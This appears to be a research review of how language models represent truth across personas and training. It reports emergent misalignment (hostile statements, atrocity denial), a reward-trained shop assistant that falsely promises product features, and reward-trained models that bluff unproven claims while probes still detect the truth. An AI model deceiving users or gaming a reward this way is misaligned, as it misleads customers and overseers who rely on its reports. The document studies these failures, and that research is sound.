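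In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier version of the hypothesis to explain how a model could tell truth from falsehood without labels. No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by imitating any one source. But reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model could group them into a truthful persona.

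They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which shared no facts with the training set, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on a quarter as many true answers worked about as well, while training on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement.

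TruthfulQA's true answers also have a recognisable style, which the model could have learnt instead of truthfulness. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters found that truthful training raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. There is therefore better evidence that an untruthful manner of answering carries over to new subjects than that a truthful one does.

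Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so the same sign could mean addition in one author's equations and subtraction in another's. In one version, two authors were reliable about nearly every operator and two about hardly any. A probe could predict, before the network answered, whether the answer would be correct, even for operators missing from the probe's training data. Prediction was harder when each author was reliable about a different set of operators. A network seems to need groups of consistently reliable authors to learn a general truthful persona.

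In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining in larger models, but for values rather than facts. They added an invented persona's first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents, then gave all their models the same post-training. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while models trained on them only near the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without them. The benefits shrank when the post-training dialogues didn't match the persona. The speakers that post-training can select therefore depend on which ones pretraining has made available, at least in models of up to 3 billion weights.

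### What follows if beliefs belong to personas

Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues point out that the author may know this is wrong or may share the mistake. Similarly, a model that speaks as a folk healer could in some sense know better than the healer.

If the network keeps a single assessment of the arthritis claim for all its personas, a truth probe should give the same result whoever is speaking, and the model should give up the healer's claim fairly easily when challenged. If belief depends on the persona, the probe's score should change with the speaker, and the model should reason from the healer's false claims when it speaks as the healer. In both cases, changing the persona should change many of the model's claims at once to match the new persona's views, and two checkpoints prompted to speak as the same persona should largely agree.

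Text outside a conversation offers another test. If post-training changed only the assistant, a post-trained model should continue an ordinary web page about knuckles much as its base model would. Marks and colleagues find that completions outside dialogues usually do resemble a base model's, but they report an exception. In one prompt, a user says a coin flip will decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it had the coin land on the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and on the other side 1%. Its base model stayed near 50% over many such prompts.

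The assistant's preferences had evidently affected a prediction about a coin in someone else's message. Marks and colleagues do not claim their account explains everything an assistant does, and they leave open whether post-training also creates preferences that belong to no persona.

### Fifteen historical characters

Historical figures suit this question because many of their false beliefs are on record. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses ten of them, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracks only present-day truth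 should give similar scores to both sets, whichever character is speaking.

They compared five ways of changing a model:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions, answered in the first person, suggested the character without naming it.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character.
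- Character training used a longer procedure. The researchers wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.
- Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, which is broad bad conduct after narrow training.

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm humans. According to the persona selection model, this happens because a malicious person would put security holes into someone's code without being asked, so training on such examples makes a malicious assistant more likely. If the users in the training examples request insecure code, the same replies no longer suggest malice, and the broad misconduct does not appear.

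Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and only 50% of the time with the biographical questions. After training on bad medical advice, 6% of the model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

To measure internal change, Sturgeon and colleagues scaled a truth probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1. The "lift" is how far training raised the score of the false claims. They also tested behaviour by writing a false claim into the model's side of a conversation. They then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For the three kinds of training, the results on Llama 3.3 70B were:

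| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons consistently from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning taught the model to speak as Darwin but hardly changed how it represented Darwin's mistakes. The mistakes' average score rose from about 0.38 to 0.43, while claims that people accepted then and still accept scored 0.86. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim but stayed in character. For example, it could withdraw the claim that the aether exists and still sound like Darwin. The same models defended 65% of the characters' true beliefs, so a modest manner doesn't explain the withdrawals.

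This result fits a network that keeps its own assessment while a character voices a different one. The fit isn't perfect, because the models defended 14% of the false claims their characters believed but only 0.5% of those the characters would have rejected. Among the characters' false beliefs, the models also tended to defend those with higher probe scores, from about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% of claims one standard deviation above it.

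Character training went further, leading the models both to defend the characters' false beliefs and to deny modern truths that the characters could not have accepted. They denied these truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern less strongly, defending 42% of the false beliefs after character training and 17% after persona fine-tuning.

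The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The lift for emergent misalignment covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its two behavioural figures average over thirteen kinds of claim. Elsewhere, the paper describes the +0.12 for character training as the rise of believed claims relative to rejected ones, measured at an earlier layer than the +0.28. The difference in behaviour between persona fine-tuning and the other two methods is too large for these mismatches to explain, but the exact order of the lifts is less certain.

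### When the truth direction rotates

Some of this training changed the truth direction itself. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. At a late layer of Llama, the cosine between the original truth direction and the refitted one averaged 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, and it was 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues emphasise 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, which comes from an earlier layer, so 0.82 is the fairer comparison. Ordinary assistant training left the truth direction nearly unchanged in the smaller models that Du and colleagues studied.

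A rotation can distort the results of both frozen and refitted probes, so Sturgeon and colleagues used both. For emergent misalignment, the frozen probe gave a larger lift than the refitted one (0.48 versus 0.29 for atrocity denial). The rotation cannot have produced that lift, because the frozen probe's direction stayed fixed.

The result for character training depends much more on the method. Claims the characters believe rose by 0.20 relative to claims they reject under a refitted probe, but by only 0.04 under the frozen probe. When the researchers kept the frozen probe's direction but reset its 0 and 1 points using the trained model, the gap was 0.39. After they removed the direction that separates believed from rejected claims, 61% of the gap under the refitted probe remained. Something about the characters' beliefs did move towards "true", but the shift could be anywhere from slight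 to substantial.

To check whether emergent misalignment had a larger effect only because it involved more training, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to speak as Ada Lovelace with the same settings and the same number of examples, 7,049. This model defended Lovelace's false beliefs 3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods 46% of the time. The rates of reasoning consistently from these claims were 26% and 91%. Probe scores for atrocity denial also rose in a different model trained on insecure code instead of bad medical advice, though by less.

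Emergent misalignment affected some factual claims more than others. The probe lift was 0.29 for atrocity denial and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but only 0.01 for plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models still defended plain errors at high rates, so much of their firmness was a tendency to defend whatever they appeared to have just said. That tendency varied with the claim, since the Llama version defended 56% of the falsehoods but only 35% of ordinary truths.

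Some of the claims also mix fact with approval. One calls Hitler "a visionary leader", so a probe might be responding to a change in approval rather than in factual belief. These results are therefore weak evidence that emergent misalignment changes a model's factual knowledge in general.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview. But under the persona selection model, emergent misalignment also selects a character. Both could be right if the misaligned character became the model's default and Darwin did not. One could check by giving the original and misaligned models the same prompt, such as the opening of a history textbook, and comparing their probe scores. If the difference disappeared, the change would be in which character the model speaks as.

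### Why a conversation can do what a prompt does not

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting a model into a character changes its internal representation of truth very little. This seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can invert such representations without any training. These conversations also changed the models' answers. After the conversation in which a chatbot ends up calling itself a god, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. After the conversation about machine consciousness, accuracy on that subject fell from 86% to 36%.

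The conflict is smaller when one compares similar claims. Lampinen and colleagues found inversions only for questions on the subject of the conversation, while accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 95% in both cases. The system prompt for Darwin listed his era and areas of knowledge but didn't mention the aether or most of the other 119 false beliefs. Most of the claims Sturgeon and colleagues tested were therefore more like the general questions, which the conversations hardly affected.

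This would also explain why a truth probe usually classified false claims as true when Slocum and colleagues argued for them in a prompt to the same model. A claim's representation may change only if the claim, or something close to it, is asserted in the context.

The way a context presents the character may matter too. A system prompt that says "You are Charles Darwin" openly assigns the model a role, whereas in the replayed conversations the model appeared to have already said strange things in its own voice. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect, which also suggests that open pretence has less influence. The biographical questions used by Sturgeon and colleagues did come with answers attributed to the model, but these were about the character's life, and half the time the model didn't identify as the character.

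The two groups also read the internal states at different places. Lampinen and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and recorded the state at the model's answer. For each question q, they compared the probe's score φ for the factual answer a⁺ with its score for the false answer a⁻:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A negative margin means false answers scored higher overall. Sturgeon and colleagues placed a statement in the user's message and read the model's state at the statement's last token, before the character had been asked for an opinion. They got similar results when they moved the statement to the model's own turn, so its position in the conversation probably doesn't fully explain the results. But even then the model wasn't answering a question, and the character's view might appear only when the model has to answer one.

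They also used a different main measure, which compared false claims that the character believed with false claims that the character rejected. This comparison can't show whether "the aether transmits light" came to score higher than its own denial. It does show that prompting affected the two groups differently. Probe scores fell for true and false statements alike, but at one middle layer they fell by 0.91 for the believed falsehoods and by 1.88 for the rejected ones. So "little change" means that the characters' beliefs did not cross over to the "true" side, even though the prompt changed their scores.

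Model size probably doesn't explain the conflict. Lampinen and colleagues saw strong inversions in the 27-billion-weight Gemma, weaker ones in the 12-billion version and little change in the 4-billion version. If that trend held across model families, the 70-billion-weight Llama should have been easier to move.

The most plausible explanation therefore combines what the context asserts with whether the model appears to have said it sincerely. An easy test would be to replay a conversation in which the model, speaking as Darwin, has argued for the aether, and then ask it about the aether and other beliefs of the period.

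Lampinen and colleagues also tested how closely the representation follows the role. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representation swung back and forth with the speaker. When they ended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the representation moved partway back. A probe in such a conversation detects at most a persona-conditional belief, which can change as quickly as the persona does.

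### When the belief is about the speaker

So far the personas have differed in their beliefs about the world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, changed what a model says about itself. They started from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a few core beliefs about the self shape how people react to events, what they notice and whether they try.

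They wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believes the opposite of one of these. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on the reactions from one belief at a time. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. Besides immediate reactions, it covered memory, coping and explanations of events, which were not part of the training. On these new topics, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. The trained belief made up about half of the choices with the same positive or negative tone. General gloominess would have raised all three negative beliefs equally, giving each about a third.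 The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained to react as someone incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to react as someone capable. The training reactions to late buses contained nothing about those facts. Training had changed the model's belief about the speaker, which changed how often it gave an answer.

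In signal detection terms, the model's criterion for answering became stricter. From its answers alone, the model would appear to have lost knowledge. Its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA could even rise, since the benchmark counts noncommittal answers as truthful.

The study compared models trained on opposite beliefs, so some of the three- to sixfold difference may arise because the "capable" models guess more readily. The researchers also selected questions that the models answered correctly, so the results show that knowledge can survive such training, but not that all of it did.

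The new self-image was more than an association with certain phrases. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce the shift, and the trained belief persisted when the model took on another role. This persistence is evidence against the simple view that a persona's beliefs disappear when the model stops playing it. The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were framed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 17 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. But no framing removed the shift, and the model's judgements about other people changed along with its judgements about itself.

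This was not emergent misalignment either. Models trained on these beliefs gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the usual test questions, compared with 9% to 17% for models trained to be misaligned.

### Moving a persona between checkpoints

If the speakers exist before post-training, training may select one by strengthening a feature for that kind of speaker, which would be a form of reweighting. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found such features in 2025, according to Marks and colleagues. They split the internal states of GPT-4o into features and looked for those that became more active in its misaligned versions. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced that behaviour.

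The helpful assistant may have a similar origin. Marks and colleagues describe a direction called the "Assistant Axis", along which the assistant is far from most other characters and close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters with similar traits. They caution that researchers may understand features inherited from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make post-training look more like selection than it is.

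If a feature predates post-training, it should also work in a model that never had the training that strengthened it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, extracted a direction for misaligned behaviour from those models' internal states, and added it to the internal states of another model that shared only its pretraining with them. This made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The effect was small, but it appeared in all eight test questions, none of which was about code.

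Other tests also suggest that the direction predates post-training and affects behaviour. A classifier could detect it in the base model with a score of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no difference. The direction was not the only cause, since some misaligned answers remained.

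Drake and Eberstadt also considered whether the misconduct came from undoing the model's assistant training. Fine-tuning on secure code moved the instruction-tuned models back towards the base model about as much as fine-tuning on insecure code did. But only models trained on insecure code through a small set of added weights moved towards the misaligned persona. In these models, a stronger misaligned persona explained the misconduct better than a general return to the base model did.

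However, the four kinds of harmful training did not share a single direction for a bad character. Their directions overlapped only slightly, with a cosine of 0.27 between insecure code and bad medical advice and 0.12 or less for the other pairs. The transplanted direction also did not affect every model. When the researchers added it to the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen, none of 800 answers to the same eight questions was misaligned.

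The rate of misalignment also depended on which weights were trained. When Drake and Eberstadt trained only a small set of added weights on insecure code, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. They suggest that training all the weights can directly build a mechanism specifically for writing insecure code, but a few added weights can't easily do this, so training them strengthens an existing persona that would write such code anyway.

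This makes it harder to generalise from experiments with added weights to assistants such as OLMo 2, whose developers trained all the weights. Sturgeon and colleagues also used added weights for persona fine-tuning. Their result for emergent misalignment may be less affected, because training Qwen on bad medical advice caused broad misconduct under both methods, in 25% of answers with added weights and 22% when all the weights were trained.

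Even when training strengthens a persona, blocking that change may not prevent the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt trained all of Qwen's weights on bad medical advice while pushing its internal states away from the misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, whereas pushing in random directions did not increase them. Training can apparently produce the same behaviour without strengthening a persona the model already had.

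## Training for approval or reward

In most of the experiments so far, a model learnt from text that someone else had written. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, sometimes for something other than truth, such as whether they please a customer. The score depends only on what the model says, so its answers could come to differ from what it represents as true.

### A shop assistant trained to please

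Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this in a simulated online shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that shows no regard for the truth. In each scenario, a customer choosing between three products sees only their prices, while the assistant also has a list of features. The customer asks for one feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave. The researchers listed that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model sorted the assistant's claims about the feature into the same three categories.

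The trained assistants came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which rewarded models for customers' immediate satisfaction. In one example, the list didn't specify whether the cheapest microwave had a quick-start button. Before this training, the assistant said so. Afterwards it told the customer that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. The table shows how the claims of Llama-3-8B changed:

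| The list | Claims the feature is there | Says it is unclear | Says it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Leaves it unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Rules it out | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The older Llama-2-7B changed similarly. It went from claiming features that were ruled out by the list in 18.8% of cases before training to doing so in 70.9% afterwards.

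### What the fall from 0.575 to 0.269 measures

Liang and colleagues summarised the table with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each category in one set always goes with a different category in the other:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1))), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

N is the number of replies and k is the number of categories, here three. The expected counts are those we would see if the claims were unrelated to the list. Before training, the assistant claimed the feature in 40% of all replies, so we would expect about 481 such claims in the 1,200 scenarios where the list ruled it out, but there were about 142. Over all nine cells, χ² fell from about 2,390 before training to about 520 afterwards, and V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. A customer could therefore learn much less about a product from the assistant's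 claims after training.

V can fall because sensitivity falls or because the criterion changes. In the rows where the list includes the feature or rules it out, sensitivity fell from 2.3 to 1.5 by the signal detection formulas, and the criterion for claiming the feature fell from about 0 to −1.2. If only the criterion had changed, the assistant would have claimed a missing feature 53% of the time instead of 68%. So most of the increase in false claims came from the lower criterion, but a constant offset doesn't explain all of it.

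### Uncommitted or confused

Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Cramér's V can't show this, because it compares the claims with the list and not with anything the model believes. To estimate belief, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and took the probability of "yes" as its degree of belief. They then computed a "Bullshit Index":

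index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this probability and the claim, coded as 1 if the assistant told the customer that the feature was there and 0 otherwise. The index is high when claims are unrelated to beliefs. It is low for an honest speaker and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are reliably the opposite of their beliefs. Training raised it by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

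But the index can also rise when only the model's criterion for saying "yes" changes. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to four products having a feature. If it tells customers that only the first two have it, the index is 0.05. If it starts saying the third does too, the index rises to 0.27, although its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. A higher index therefore does not by itself show that a model is indifferent to truth.

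The multiple-choice answer comes from the same trained weights as the sales talk, so training could have changed it too. The question also had no "unknown" option, so neither answer was right when the list left the feature unspecified. Liang and colleagues concede that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

Still, the model's sales talk and its direct answers disagreed, as the quiz answers and the letters to the pianist did in the imaginary case. If a trained model answers correctly when asked directly, it can still read the list, so training hasn't confused it in that sense. A wrong answer would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have been continuing its sales talk. The shop is also an easy case for preserving information, since the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember them.

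The evidence that the model is "uncommitted" is weaker than the evidence that it is "not confused". The model may have lowered its criterion, or it may have learnt to speak as a pushier salesperson, since the prompt casts it as a shop's chatbot. *RLHS* provides some evidence for a broad change of this kind. When the ratings took account of how the purchase turned out, training made the assistant admit that features were missing. It also raised scores on TruthfulQA. The training covered only shopping, which doesn't teach a model the facts that TruthfulQA tests, so a more truthful persona or a different criterion explains the improvement better than new knowledge does.

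### When a checkable reward pays for bluffing

Developers also train models with rewards that a program calculates, so the model has no person to please. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that such rewards can still teach a model to make false claims. Suppose a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the program might reward the answer "correct" whenever the function passes its tests. If the tests miss a bug, the model will then always be rewarded for falsely calling the function correct.

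Their main experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure. If p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. If p4 instead requires p6, which nothing establishes, it is underivable. The model received a reward of 1 for answering "derivable" with a valid proof and b = 0.6 for answering "derivable" without one. It received r for answering "underivable" only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow. The researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate the problem with code.

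The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on such puzzles. The checker accepted a share p = 0.77 of its lists. On an underivable puzzle, a bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

When r was 0.621, the ratio was 0.80, and the model stopped giving honest answers within 60 training steps. When r was 0.831, the ratio was 1.07, and at the end of two runs the model answered 94% and 96% of the underivable puzzles honestly.

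### The full condition

This comparison ignores the derivable puzzles, on which "derivable" is the right answer. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of n answers to each puzzle and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If h is the probability that the model answers "underivable", the group pushes it towards that answer by an average of

(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for "underivable" − average reward for "derivable")

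The term h(1 − h) is zero if the model always gives the same answer, because the group then has no difference between answers to learn from. The difference in reward is pr − b on an underivable puzzle and −c on a derivable one, with c about 1. A push on one kind of puzzle also moves the answers to the other kind. If s is the relative strength of this spillover, honest answers to underivable puzzles become more likely when

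W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c > 0

which Bottman and Oblomkov rearrange as

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = sW_o c / (W_t b)

W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the underivable puzzles, W_o is the same sum over the derivable ones, and p̃ is the success rate p, weighted in the same way. At the start, s was 1.03 and W_o was 1.57 times W_t, so κ was about 2.7 and training favoured bluffing unless the ratio exceeded 3.7. But the model soon became certain about the derivable puzzles, which reduced W_o, and κ fell close to zero within 13 to 18 steps. In runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. The condition is approximate and predicts only the direction of a single step.

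The success rate also changes during training, which explains the "race" in the title. Just below a ratio of 1, bluffs replace honest attempts, but the remaining honest attempts get better because the checker rewards only valid lists. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered, to between 68% and 85% honest. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate as at the start of training. All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

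Tests of the threshold covered seven conditions in logic, code and school mathematics, and no run that started above 1 ended in collapse. However, many of the results near the threshold come from a single run, and the largest model had only 3.8 billion weights. A higher reward for the honest verdict isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, one code model recognised only 45% of the correct programs, down from 80%.

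In the mathematics condition, "I don't know" was the answer that needed no checking. It earned 0, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong one lost λ. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns more than 0 on average only when λ is below p/(1 − p), which is 2.34 for a model that is right about 70% of the time. Two runs with λ at four times that threshold ended with the model saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems. These included every new problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, so the answer no longer indicated what the model could solve.

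### A probe in models that always bluff

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, in layer 27 of 36, to separate derivable from underivable puzzles. It was 99% accurate. Ten runs from this starting model collapsed, and the final models recognised at most 1% of underivable puzzles. In the table, AUC is the chance that a derivable puzzle is ranked above an underivable one.

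| Probe on the puzzles | Collapsed runs | Runs that ended honest |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |
| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Frozen probe with its original threshold, accuracy | 51–73% | 91–99.6% |

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models stopped reporting the truth but still represented it. The evidence for the second claim is strong. A linear probe is too simple to solve the puzzles itself, so the models must still have been computing whether the goal followed. Training also continued to favor this computation, because valid proofs still earned the full reward. Training with a reward that never depended on whether the goal followed might preserve less of this information.

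Applying the probe's original threshold suggests a different conclusion. Positive scores meant "derivable", and in the collapsed models the average score of underivable puzzles had risen to between +2 and +13, compared with between +22 and +27 for derivable ones. The frozen probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models themselves now did in their answers. If the original threshold marks what a model takes to be true, these models had come to believe that many underivable puzzles were derivable, but if only the order of the scores matters, they still knew the difference between the two kinds of puzzle.

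These readings are hard to tell apart because the model gives its verdict at the start of its reply, and the probe reads the state just before that. The starting model was nearly always right, so the truth about a puzzle and the answer it was about to give almost always coincided. The probe may therefore have learnt to detect the coming answer, in which case its scores would move towards "derivable" when the answers did. The remaining separation might only mean that the model gave "derivable" a lower probability on underivable puzzles, like the small Qwen3 model that answered "YES" every time but still ranked its cases well. Comparing the probe with the log-odds of the answers would test this, as would a probe at an earlier position.

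### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Supervised fine-tuning can also create a mismatch between a model's answers and what probes detect. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already an assistant, on a set of questions and answers. This made it much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. Probes still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well, including probes fitted before the training and applied unchanged. After just 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know", much of the model's original behaviour returned.

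Shi and colleagues infer that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but could no longer express them. The frozen probes are good evidence that some signal survived, but they don't show that it concerns the model's own knowledge, because unanswerable questions may be worded more strangely. A better test would use ordinary questions, only some of which the model can answer. The quick recovery is also ambiguous without a control model that had never learnt to answer "I don't know", for the reasons Jain and colleagues' experiments showed.

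They also tried to repair the model by restoring the original values of selected neurons, about 20% of the weights, and adding a calculated correction. The useful measure is the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. Over five tests, this gap averaged 31 percentage points after the fine-tuning and 43 after the repair. Restoring the neurons without the correction gave only 33 points, while restoring random neurons with the correction gave 36. This is weak evidence that particular neurons control honest expression. On FalseQA, the test they had used for the probes, the gap shrank from 23 points to 18 because the repair mostly made the model readier to refuse, including on many more answerable questions.

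### A signal that survives but moves

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Probes fitted separately to each model separated two groups of prompts perfectly (AUC 1.00). But the cosine similarity between the two models' probe directions averaged only about 0.45 across layers and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle of the network.

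The two groups were reasoning problems and factual questions, so the result isn't about truth. A classifier based only on which words the prompts contained separated them with an AUC of 0.99. When groups are this easy to separate, many different directions can separate them, and two probes may differ for that reason alone. Nabi partly answers this objection by also comparing the differences between the groups' average states, which had rotated just as far. The finding is consistent with frozen probes continuing to work, since an old direction can still separate two groups if enough of the difference between them lies along it.

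### Which accounts survive

The puzzle results rule out the possibility that the model completely lost the distinction between derivable and underivable goals. They also rule out a wrapper confined to the last few layers, because the scores had already changed by layer 27. An offset added earlier in the network fits the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a spillover close to 1 before reinforcement learning, which they compare to shifting a single bias shared by both kinds of puzzle. In the toy model, that shift would be a change in the constant b.

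The readout could also have changed, with the last position drawing less on the result of the derivation than it did before. That would explain why the frozen probe ranked puzzles slightly less well in the collapsed models. Patching states from the starting model into a collapsed one, first at the puzzle's own positions and then at the last position, would help locate such a change. The probes also don't rule out a changed belief about individual puzzles, if the old threshold is the right one. To test for that, a researcher could give a collapsed model another task that depends on whether the goal follows but doesn't reward saying "derivable".

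The persona account could also explain both the puzzle and shop cases. Training may have made the model speak as someone who claims proofs they don't have, or as a salesperson who promises every feature. A researcher could give the shop model the same list of features and ask it to write as an independent product tester. If the false claims disappeared, the training would have changed how the model speaks as a seller more than its understanding of the list.
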